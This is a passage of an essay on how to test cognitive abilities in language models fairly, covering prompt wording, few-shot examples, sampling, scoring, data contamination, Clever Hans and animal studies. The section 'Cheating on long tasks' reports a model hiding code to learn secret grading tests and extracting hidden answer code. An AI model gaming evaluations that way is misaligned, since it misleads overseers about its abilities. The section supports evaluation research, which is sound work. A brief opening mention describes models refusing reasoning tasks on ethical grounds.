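A prompt can also contain instructions that the tester didn't write. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes giving seven models reasoning tasks from psychology. Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 came with a default system prompt, text that the software puts before the user's question. With this prompt, they generally refused to answer on ethical grounds, so the researchers removed it. The largest Llama 2 had no such prompt and often refused anyway. A tester who scored these refusals as wrong answers would be counting the models' caution as poor reasoning.

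### Worked examples

An experimenter can let people practise and tell them when they go wrong. Models usually get a few-shot prompt instead, which contains a few examples of the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which such examples removed an apparent human advantage. Lakretz and colleagues had compared people with language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the farmer who the neighbours know feeds are hungry". Each verb has to agree with its own subject across the words in between, so "are" goes with "dogs" and "feeds" with "farmer". People did better than the models, but the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no context for the task.

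Lampinen then gave models a prompt with a few examples, intended to match the preparation that people had received. With this prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people were tested on.

The models may have learned from the examples what the task was, or they may have learned something about nested clauses. The same is true of the people's training, so the second comparison is fairer than the first either way. Neither comparison measures how well people or models would do if they understood the task but had no practice. Examples without nesting would help measure this, since they show what the task is without showing how to handle the difficult part.

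Ivanova, citing Lampinen's study, advises that people and models should face the same conditions unless a researcher can justify a difference. Her advice also means that if people do well on a task without practice, a model with human-level ability should manage it without examples.

### Wording and the order of options

The choice of verb can affect how a model scores on a false-belief test. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on 192 versions of 12 short stories. In each story, a character puts an object in one place, such as a book in a box, and someone else moves it to another, such as a basket. In the false-belief versions, the character is away during the move, so she should expect the book to be in the box. In the true-belief versions, she watches the move, so she should expect it to be in the basket.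 The last sentence stops just before the location and reads either "she thinks the book is in the" or "she goes to get the book from the". The model's answer is the location to which it assigns the higher probability.

The table shows the accuracy of four base models from the OLMo 2 family at the end of their main training on text.

| Story and wording | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
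| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the original location in 93.8% of the false-belief stories, where the character missed the move. A tester who used only those stories would have taken that as its score. But the model also chose the original location in 81.2% of the stories where she saw the move, so what she had seen made a difference of only about 13 points. With "goes to get", the figures were 54.2% and 10.4%, a difference of about 44 points. The model therefore had a much higher false-belief score with "thinks", even though its answers depended less on what the character knew. The same was true of the largest model.

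Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the verb itself causes this. People tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure that Bo went or know that he didn't, and "knows" when they know he went. A model trained on such text may learn to associate "thinks" with a mistaken belief. To test this, they computed the average difference between an instruction-tuned model's internal states for the two wordings. When they added this difference while the model processed "goes to get" stories, its false-belief accuracy rose and its true-belief accuracy fell. This is good evidence that the verb has a causal effect, though they compared only two ways of ending the story.

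The wording affects people too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 41 open models and 613 people to the same stories. The verb "thinks" pushed people towards the original location about as much as it pushed the median model, so sensitivity to this verb is not evidence that models process the stories in a non-human way. What the character had seen affected people's answers more than those of any model. People answered correctly 82.7% of the time, and the best models 74.5%.

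Both groups balanced the order in which the stories mentioned the two locations, so a habit of picking the last one mentioned can't explain the results. Tests with fixed answers need a similar balance. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe" on a set of medical questions where "yes" was too often the right answer. Newer models had less of this bias and scored lower as a result. Dentella and colleagues avoided the problem by making half of their sentences ungrammatical.

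Ivanova also warns that the language, dialect and even punctuation of a prompt can change a model's answers. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* supports her point about language. It tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the same three tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian, and language had a significant effect on every task. In the Wason selection task, where the subject decides which cards to turn over to check a rule, the models did better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian, which showed signs of confirmation bias (a tendency to look only for evidence that fits the rule). A tester who used only English would have missed this. Trying several versions of a prompt is therefore sensible, but reporting only the best one inflates the score.

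### Room for reasoning

Participants in Dentella and colleagues' study took a median of 9.22 minutes to respond to 110 sentences, or about five seconds each. That is enough time for a person to reread a sentence and change their mind before pressing a key, which a model that has to answer at once can't do. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. They also cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who raised a model's scores on hard mathematics and science questions by letting it write more before it answered.

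Some testers forbid intermediate steps to keep the comparison between models uniform. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) gives this reason for asking for direct answers, and lists the choice as a limitation. Uniform conditions can still favour some models over others. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training for reasoning improved accuracy overall but made false-belief stories with "goes to get" harder. They scored every model by the probabilities it gave the two locations directly after the story, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning. The result therefore shows how the training affected the models' immediate answers, but gives little evidence of how well these models handle false beliefs in normal use.

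Giving a model more room to write doesn't always improve a test. If the test is meant to measure an immediate sense of what sounds right, a model that writes a paragraph about adverb placement may be applying textbook rules instead.

### Reading out the answer

Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to paired sentences instead of asking whether each sentence was grammatical. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. The two GPT-3 models scored at or near the maximum on every phenomenon except centre embedding, the nesting of clauses in the middle of a sentence. People also did badly on it, getting 47.1% correct. They were more likely to accept a sentence as grammatical when the models gave it a higher probability relative to its partner, with correlations of 0.74 for davinci2 and 0.67 for davinci3.

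Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, replied that this was a different test. More than half of the sentences were new, and people had judged sentences one at a time, whereas the models only had to rank two. If probabilities reflect grammar, they argued, there should be a cut-off that separates good sentences from bad ones. They looked for it using surprisal, which measures how improbable a model finds a text:

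surprisal of a sentence = −Σₜ log P(wordₜ | the words before it)

The best cut-off sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. When Dentella and colleagues had asked the models directly, the figures were 59.0% and 55.6%.

This reanalysis is flawed because surprisal is summed over words. A long grammatical sentence about an ancient manuscript will usually have a higher surprisal than a short ungrammatical one made of common words. A single cut-off therefore sorts sentences partly by length and vocabulary, so we would expect the poor result even from a model that had learned every rule. In Hu and colleagues' pairs, these differences mostly cancel out. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also sides with Hu and colleagues, arguing that Dentella and colleagues' negative results need strong qualification.

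Leivada and colleagues are right, though, that people can judge a single sentence without being misled by its length, and ranking pairs doesn't show that a model can do that. They also point out that Hu and colleagues compared people's answers to a question with the models' probabilities, and had no data from people on the pairs. The pairs support the conclusion that the models had learned which forms are grammatical, but not that they could recognise an ungrammatical sentence when asked about one.

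Different ways of computing probabilities may also give different scores. OLMo 2 13B scored 74.5% in Trott and colleagues' study, but its four scores on the same stories in the table above average 64.1%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected the probabilities so that the probability of a word like "box" did not include that of longer words that start with it, such as "boxes". Trott and colleagues describe no such correction. The two groups also seem to have used versions of the model from different points in training, so the correction may not account for the whole difference.

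### How many answers to collect

Because the software usually picks tokens by chance, the same prompt can produce a "yes" and then a "no". A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much the answers vary. It changes the softmax formula to:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

As *T* approaches zero, the most probable token gets all the probability, and the model gives the same answer each time. *CogBench* (2024), a benchmark based on seven psychology experiments, uses a temperature of zero. Dentella and colleagues instead kept the default settings and measured how much the answers varied. They estimated that a model's answer differed from its previous answer to the same sentence 18% to 26% of the time, and they saw this instability as further evidence against the models having human-like grammar.

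Random sampling alone could produce about that much switching. If a model says "yes" with probability *p* each time, two successive answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A model that gave its preferred answer a probability of 85% to 90% for every sentence would switch 18% to 26% of the time. Dentella and colleagues accept that the models are random but argue that the randomness should affect only how an answer is phrased, not whether it is yes or no. That is a reasonable requirement for a product but a less convincing test of grammar, because setting the temperature to zero would remove the switching without changing anything the network had learned. It would also hide the difference between a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99%.

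But sampling doesn't explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%.

The participants switched less often as the repetitions went on, but the models didn't. People remember having seen a sentence before, whereas a model has that information only if the earlier questions and answers are still in its prompt.

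Repeating a whole test also matters, especially if the test is short. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* reports giving each exam to ChatGPT and DeepSeek three times in the same way. On one set of quizzes, DeepSeek scored 71.4%, 85.7% and 76.2%, so someone who ran those quizzes only once could have reported any of these scores. In the other five comparisons, the runs differed by at most 5.3 points.

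### Scoring

The participants in the grammar study answered with one of two keys, so their answers were easy to score, but a model can give a reply that is hard to score. Leivada and colleagues found that Hu and colleagues, who had asked models to reply with C or N, counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct. Leivada and colleagues don't say how many replies were like this, so it is unclear how much they affected the scores.

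Scorers can also be too strict. For *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), two people rechecked models' open-ended answers and judged that the earlier scoring had been ungenerous or wrong for 25% of them. Some of those answers differed from the expected one but were soundly justified.

The answer key can also be disputable. Dentella and colleagues marked sentences that used "themselves" for one person as ungrammatical, though some English speakers accept them. They also marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of their participants accepted sentences of that type. Dentella and colleagues attribute most human departures from the key to lapses such as tiredness or distraction, though they allow for some variation between speakers. Hu and colleagues think that many of the speakers have different grammars. The "themselves" data support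 Hu and colleagues, because one group of participants agreed with the key and the other accepted every sentence, whereas tired or distracted people would make more scattered mistakes.

Many testers now have a language model score the answers. Ivanova warns against relying on this, because a question that is hard for the model under test may also be hard for the model that marks it. Recent medical studies give her some support:

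- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations*, human experts agreed well with one another (0.754 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while a panel of AI judges agreed poorly (0.280).
- *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* gives a median total score of 16 from human raters and 18 or 19 from three models.
- For *Between Help and Harm*, two people rated replies to users in a mental health crisis on a five-point scale, and their ratings were within one point of each other 95.3% of the time. Three model judges were within one point of the first rater between 76.8% and 82.6% of the time.

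These studies all concern medical advice, where a fluent answer can be dangerously wrong. Model judges may do better when they only have to check whether a reply names the box or the basket.

### What the human participants are told

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers who claim a machine has beaten people often omit basic facts about the people. One such claim, about image classification, relied on a single human annotator. Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and machines matching questions, running a pilot to check that people understand the task, including easy questions to detect inattention, and reporting how much people vary. Testers also shouldn't assume people would get everything right, since about a fifth of people think 400 is "more even" than 798, according to *Language models and psychological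 sciences*.

Dentella and colleagues did much of what Cowley and colleagues recommend. They included easy sentences as attention checks and excluded 14 people who failed them, though no model could be excluded for inattention. They also gave each participant sentences from only one of the eight phenomena, while the models received sentences from all eight in random order. Each participant saw ten sentences ten times each, five grammatical and five ungrammatical, all testing the same point of grammar. This must have made it easier to compare the sentences and notice what the test was about, and it may partly explain why people became more accurate with repetition.

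Hu and colleagues repeated the outright question with the instruction that people had seen, to reply with C or N. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people by Dentella and colleagues' answer key, although the complaint about scoring applies here. But davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance. The wording of the prompt had caused davinci3's extreme bias towards "yes", but removing the bias did not make the model good at the task.

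This rerun directly tests Ivanova's advice to use the same conditions for people and models. Davinci3 scored near chance under the human instructions but near the maximum with sentence pairs, a method fitted to what language models do. Under Firestone's principle of fitting the task to each subject, the pairs are the better choice, and Ivanova allows such departures if researchers justify and report them. Which result to rely on depends on whether the claim is about knowing grammar rules or judging sentences.

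Other parts of Ivanova's list are harder to test. She advises researchers to check whether a success carries over to other tests, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues did something close to this when they gave credit only if a model was right with both verbs. She also warns that a company can change or withdraw a model, making the experiment impossible to repeat. This happened to the GPT-3 model in an earlier study that Trott and colleagues set out to replicate, which is one reason they used open models. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) offer a standard procedure that emphasises robust collection of answers, and use it to replicate five classic psychology experiments. Their replications show that one procedure can serve quite different tasks, but to show that it makes the conclusions more valid, they would also need evidence that its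 scores predict what models do elsewhere.

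## Sceptical testing: successes that do not show the ability

Fitting a test to a language model can raise the model's score without making the score more accurate, because the model may succeed for reasons unrelated to the target ability. Sceptical testing checks for this. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people questioning him.

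### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a German mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, spell, name musical notes and say what day of the week a date fell on. A commission that included a vet and a circus manager looked for tricks in 1904 and found none.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse on questions whose answers nobody present knew. He and von Osten each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated each sum with the answer known to them, he got 29 right. Hans also tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% when nobody had seen it. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or a bad mood couldn't explain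 the failures.

To find out how the answers reached Hans, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans gave 2 right answers out of 35 when he couldn't see the questioner. With the blinders on but the questioner in view, he got 89% right, so discomfort from the blinders didn't explain his wrong answers. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and saw that he leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which made Hans begin to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten and other people who got right answers from Hans made these movements without knowing it. Pfungst reports that anyone who made them on purpose could control the horse's answers.

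Some of the earlier controls had failed. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered around them. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans couldn't see, which would have given Hans a score of about 53% without sight and suggested that he didn't need to see.

Von Osten also theorised that Hans could hear questions spoken silently in the mind. He tested this by blocking the sound, and Hans failed 95% of the time. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans got some answers right with the sound supposedly blocked. Pfungst attributed von Osten's result to autosuggestion, because von Osten had expected the horse to fail and this expectation affected the result.

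The head-movement cue explained all of Hans's successes, so there was no longer any reason to think he could read or count. Pfungst concluded that he could do neither. The trials don't quite prove this, because a horse trained for years to wait for a head movement might do badly without one even if he could count a little.

### Answers from the training data

A language model may pass a test because its training data included descriptions of that test. In 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford reported that GPT-3 passed false-belief tests and proposed that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, had emerged in it spontaneously. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis replied in Communications of the ACM that Kosinski had based his test on two of the best-known experiments in developmental psychology. Scientific articles had cited the two original papers more than 11,000 times,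 and at least seven English Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments. GPT-3 could describe them in detail when asked.

Psychologists have good reasons to reuse standard questions with children. Doing so lets them compare results, and young children won't have read the published studies that contain the questions. Marcus and Davis think it is a very bad idea to reuse them with language models, whose training text includes those studies.

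Marcus and Davis's evidence shows that GPT-3 had the opportunity to learn the answers to false-belief tests. It doesn't show that GPT-3 passed for that reason, and they call their explanation a guess. A decisive experiment would be to remove every mention of the tests from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it still passed, but Marcus and Davis say nobody was going to do that.

The pattern of scores across tests provides weaker evidence. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, found that the best models tended to do better on older tests of theory of mind. Models have had more chance to train on older tests, but researchers also tend to write harder tests as models improve, and either could explain the trend.

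Writing new questions, the usual precaution, works against memorised answers, but changing only the names and objects leaves the plot the same. In the best-known false-belief story, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out of the room, and the model must say where Sally will look for it. A model that has read many versions of this story could learn that the answer is always the object's original location. It would then get a new version about a saxophone and a cupboard right without considering what anyone believes.

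### Cues in the questions and in the prompt

The rule "Always name the first place" relies on a surface cue, a feature of the question that lets a model predict the answer without the ability being tested. Kosinski's stories all involved false beliefs, so a program that followed this rule would have answered every question correctly. The rule fails if the test also includes stories in which the character knows the truth, but those stories can contain another cue. Shapira and colleagues note that the right answer in their true-belief stories was typically the last thing mentioned, and that models may have done well on them for that reason.

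A tester can guard against the crudest cues by working out what a strategy that requires no understanding would score. In one of the tests that Shapira and colleagues used, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether "Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen" follows from "John knows that Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen". GPT-4 scored 43%. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would score 50% on average, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 63%.

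The tester can also give the answer away in the prompt, as von Osten did with his head movements. If every worked example is a false-belief story, the model learns from them to name the object's original location. An instruction to "remember that Sally did not see the move" supplies much of the reasoning the model would otherwise have to do. In a conversation, a tester who knows the answer may ask "Are you sure?" only after mistakes and stop once the model is right, so the model can succeed by changing its answer whenever it is challenged.

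Pfungst's method works here too. A tester can write all the prompts and follow-up questions before anyone looks at the answer key, or have someone who doesn't know the answers run the conversation. She can also give the model the prompt and the answer options without the story. If the model still beats chance, something other than the story is revealing the answer.

Shapira and colleagues worried about such help and gave models no worked examples in their main comparison. They also warn that asking for a chain of thought could reveal the structure of the task. Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4's score on one test from 70% to 73% and lowered it on another from 79% to 72%. A general request to reason step by step seems unlikely to reveal where Sally will look, so their worry seems better founded for prompts that say which steps to take.

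### The best of many prompts

A score can also be too high because the tester tried many prompts and reported the best one. Suppose a test has 20 questions with two options each, and a model guesses every answer. The probability that it gets at least 14 right is the number of ways to get 14 or more right, divided by the number of possible sets of answers:

P(14 or more) = [C(20, 14) + C(20, 15) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ = 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 5.8%

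C(20, 14) is the number of ways to choose 14 questions out of 20. One such score would be mildly surprising. But if the tester tries 20 prompts and the model guesses afresh each time, the probability that at least one prompt reaches 14 is

1 − (1 − 0.058)²⁰ ≈ 70%

She could then usually report an accuracy of 70% or more for a model with no ability. About a third of the time, the model would get at least 15 right with her best prompt.

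Real prompts are rarely independent, because a model often gives the same answer to two wordings of a question. If all 20 prompts always produced the same answers, trying all of them would be the same as trying one, and the probability would stay at 5.8%. If their answers partly agree, the probability lies between 5.8% and the figure for independent prompts.

To avoid mistaking luck for ability, the tester can try all 20 prompts on one set of questions, then run only the best one on a second set and report that score. A prompt that did best by luck has no advantage on new questions, so the guessing model again has a 5.8% chance of reaching 14 out of 20. A prompt that did best because it explained the task more clearly should keep its advantage.

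The two sets have to differ in more than wording. If both contain only false-belief stories, a prompt that encourages the model to name the first place in the story will score best on the first set and do just as well on the second. When there are too few questions to divide, the tester can require a higher score instead. The chance that at least one of 20 independent prompts gets 17 or more right by guessing is about 2.5%.

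Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. A model that gets 80% of such questions right has about a 9% chance of scoring 13 or lower on any given set of 20. With 20 independent prompts, it has about an 84% chance of scoring that low on at least one. A critic who reports only the worst prompt will therefore usually report what looks like a serious weakness.

Testing a new version of a model only on questions that an earlier version got wrong can also mislead, because such a test can show improvement but not decline. Marcus and Davis had published six questions that GPT-3 got wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander tried them on a later version, which gave four reasonable answers, and concluded that the model had improved a great deal. But when Marcus and Davis reran their full list, the share of clearly right answers had risen from 45% to 50%, and the later version got some questions wrong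 that the earlier one had got right, such as how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join.

### Altered false-belief stories

Shapira and colleagues combined several of these checks in a test of 15 models from 2023 and earlier. They used six sets of questions, which covered false beliefs, motives, emotions and tactless remarks. The best model scored 96% on a set about the feelings of moving shapes. On the tactless remarks, GPT-4 answered every question correctly for only 27% of the stories, slightly below the 30% available from always giving the most common answer. But it answered 74% of the individual questions correctly, compared with 55% for that strategy, so the claim that it did no better than the strategy depends on the stricter scoring.

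For their main experiment, they altered Kosinski's stories in ways first suggested by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, so that the character would no longer be mistaken or the question would be about someone else. In one alteration, a trustworthy person tells the character that the object has moved. In another, the object is on the containers rather than in them, so the character can see it. A third makes the container transparent. One author wrote each altered story and another checked it.

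GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories. Its score fell to 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, 68.8% when the question was about another person, and 0% both when the object was visible and when the container was transparent. An older model, davinci-002, scored 71.4% and 66.7% on those last two versions.

A score of zero is more informative than 50% would have been. A merely confused model would sometimes be right by luck, but GPT-4 consistently gave the answer that would have been correct in the original story, as the rule "name the first place" predicts. This consistency also makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, although the moved-object part of the test had only 73 examples in all. Shapira and colleagues got similar results when they generated the answers again.

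But GPT-4 didn't always follow the rule, since it usually changed its answer when someone told the character about the move. Shapira and colleagues offer two other explanations for its mistakes. People seldom write down the obvious, so a model trained on their text may predict a surprising ending even when the character can see where her bananas are. Models trained to follow instructions may also treat every detail as relevant, including a misleading one. Another problem is that the transparent container tests knowledge of physical objects as well as of minds.

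In another comparison, they rewrote an existing set of moved-object questions in the same sentence-completion format as Kosinski's. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's set and 52% on the rewritten one, even after they excluded questions about what one character thinks another believes. They infer that GPT-4 was matching the Sally story. They may be right, but the rewritten set also leaves out or repeats information, and its short, mechanical stories have several people moving between rooms. Keeping track of these people could be an auxiliary demand.

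The results of Shapira and colleagues support the conclusion that 97.5% on the original stories was poor evidence of how GPT-4 would do on different ones. The researchers go much further, saying that a model that fails even one test of theory of mind does not have theory of mind in general, and that a model with a robust ability should succeed however the tester asks. Few people would meet that standard. In the study by Trott and colleagues, for example, human participants got more than a sixth of their false-belief and true-belief answers wrong.

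These results can't show how today's models would do. The 2026 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues shows that the basic problem persisted after GPT-4, at least in small open models. Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing questions and giving credit only when the model gets both right. Under that rule, OLMo 2 13B would have earned little credit for its high false-belief score with "thinks", because it got only 18.8% of the matching true-belief stories right.

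### Cheating on long tasks

Newer models can work for hours with software tools, so they can succeed on a test by breaking into it, which GPT-3 couldn't do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as how long people need for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

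METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

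The estimate depends enormously on what METR does with these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR's standard method is to count cheating attempts as failures, but it doesn't consider the resulting figure robust, nor the figures it gets by counting them as successes or discarding them. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, so a cheating attempt isn't good evidence that it can't. Counting the attempts as successes measures the wrong ability, unless the evaluation is meant to measure breaking into tests. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

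The obvious next step is to fix the bugs, state the rules more clearly and run the affected tasks again. METR believes that the prompt and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety likewise said that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

On CheatBench, the centre's own benchmark, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. CheatBench was built to measure cheating, so these rates may not match those in ordinary tests. But if the differences between models are similarly large in ordinary tests, a ranking that ignores cheating will favour the models that cheat most.

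Even an honest success on METR's tasks shows less than one might infer from how long the tasks take people. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.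 So success at coding, where a program can check the answer, had not fully carried over to work that requires judgement.

### Does an unhuman method count?

Suppose a model passes every one of these checks, and researchers then discover that it reaches its answers in a way no person would. Some people would still deny that it has the ability. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The only undisputed examples of reasoning, understanding and the like are human.
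2. So the human way of doing these things is the standard for what the words mean.
3. The model does them in a different way.
4. So it does not really do them, however well it scores.

Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism and reject it. They imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition different from the one people use. It would be odd to say that this model can't add, especially if it adds better than people do. A model that looks up each sum in a table of memorised answers is different, because it can't answer when a sum isn't in the table. They think a method should be judged by how general and flexible it is.

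Millière and Rathkopf accept the first premise and object to the second. They argue that researchers have to start from human abilities to have some idea of what to look for, but can revise their description of an ability as they learn how models work. They add that if the definition of an ability includes the physical material that carries it out, no computer could have the ability, whatever it did, and experiments could no longer answer the question.

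This second reply works against a critic who insists on neurons, but not against one who insists on a human algorithm, whatever it runs on. Insisting on an algorithm is reasonable for some abilities. If a psychologist wants to know whether a subject predicts other people's actions by imagining being in their place, a subject who predicts them equally well by another method lacks the ability in question. But hardly anyone would define addition as requiring a particular method. So the dispute depends partly on whether the tester's definition of the ability includes a method, and the tester should say whether it does before seeing the results.

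The example of addition doesn't answer a more cautious worry about unhuman methods. Shapira and colleagues point out that a person's success on one theory-of-mind task is evidence of her wider ability because psychologists have found that people's results on different tasks are correlated. We can't assume the same of a system that works differently. If a model uses an unhuman method, a short test designed for people is therefore weaker evidence about the model's ability than it would be about a person's, though the method doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf can accept this, since they also want researchers to test experimentally how general a method is.

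### Telling a general method from a shortcut

Such an experiment needs more possible questions than a lookup table could hold. A large model could conceivably memorise all million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, so a perfect score on them doesn't rule out a table. But there are 10²⁰ sums of two numbers with up to ten digits, too many for any table to hold, so a model that gets a random sample of them right must be using a more general method.

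For most abilities, nobody can count the possible questions this way. The tester has to think of a particular shortcut, find questions where it would give a different answer from the ability, and ask those. True-belief stories test for the shortcut "name the first place" in this way. The new questions should be no harder in other respects, or a failure will be ambiguous, as it was with the transparent container. Marcus and Davis similarly advise against trick questions unless a ten-year-old would see through the trick.

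The errors are also informative. A person adding numbers in her head makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer, but we don't conclude that she had memorised the short sums. A gradual decline in accuracy suggests a general method that sometimes fails, whereas a collapse as soon as the questions stop resembling the training data suggests a shortcut. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger if the wrong answers are the ones the shortcut would produce, as GPT-4's were.

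Researchers can also look inside the model for a pattern that seems to represent, say, a character's belief. Millière and Rathkopf warn that such a pattern may contribute little to what the network does. Researchers therefore have to alter the pattern and check that the answers change accordingly.

Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that a fully trained network can contain several methods for the same task at once. A model might have both a general method and a shortcut, and use whichever the question triggers. A success would then show the ability on some questions but not on others.

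## When help is fair: lessons from animals, infants and disabled test-takers

Psychologists often work with subjects who can't take the standard test. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English words, and a dyslexic pupil may not get through a page of arithmetic problems in time. The tester then has to change the test, and other researchers ask whether the change removed an obstacle or gave away part of the answer. The same question comes up whenever someone adds a helpful sentence to a language model's prompt.

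### Speech, strings and mirrors

In the late 1940s, Keith and Cathy Hayes began raising a chimpanzee named Viki at home and tried to teach her to talk. After six years she could say about four words. Robert Yerkes had already suggested in 1925, in a passage quoted in *How Animals Communicate*, that apes might do better with a simple sign language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrice Gardner thought chimpanzees might have trouble controlling their lips and tongue, so they taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 34 signs in 22 months, according to National Geographic (1978).

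Researchers still disagree about what the obstacle was. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* attributes the failure of speech training partly to anatomy. *Transition to language* rejects that explanation and describes the primate vocal tract as ready for speech. It also quotes the Hayeses' observation that Viki copied their chores, such as dusting and washing dishes, but was mostly silent. So an accommodation can work even if the tester is wrong about why the standard test failed. People who test language models can often see that a new wording raises the score but don't know which obstacle it removed.

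Sign language also brought a new problem, since a person had to decide which of an ape's movements were signs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts that collaborators accused Francine Patterson, who taught signs to a gorilla named Koko, of reading too much into Koko's signs and picking out the best anecdotes. Herbert Terrace was an enthusiast when he began working with Nim, but video recordings persuaded him that Nim's teachers had prompted many of the signs. Funding for ape language research collapsed after he published. Signing had removed an obstacle but had also let in cues like those that guided Clever Hans, so a tester who makes it easier for a subject to answer should repeat the sceptical checks on the new version of the test.

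Benjamin Beck's 1967 experiment with gibbons included such a check. Gibbons have long hands that suit swinging from branches but make it hard to pick up a string from a flat surface. Beck gave four gibbons problems that required pulling in food with a string, and he raised the ends of the strings so that the gibbons could grasp them. All four solved the simplest problem, in less than nine seconds on average, and Beck thought they did at least as well as chimpanzees had on similar problems.

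Raising a string doesn't reveal what it is attached to. But when Beck laid out a string with no food on it, all the gibbons pulled it. He thought they were interested in the string itself. If so, their success on the simplest problem is poor evidence that they understood how strings move food. In the hardest problem, the gibbon had to pull the end tied to its enclosure, which at first moved the food further away. The gibbons solved this 12 times, but in 11 of those trials they pulled the wrong end first. Raising the strings had removed a demand on the gibbons' hands, but how much they understood remained unclear.

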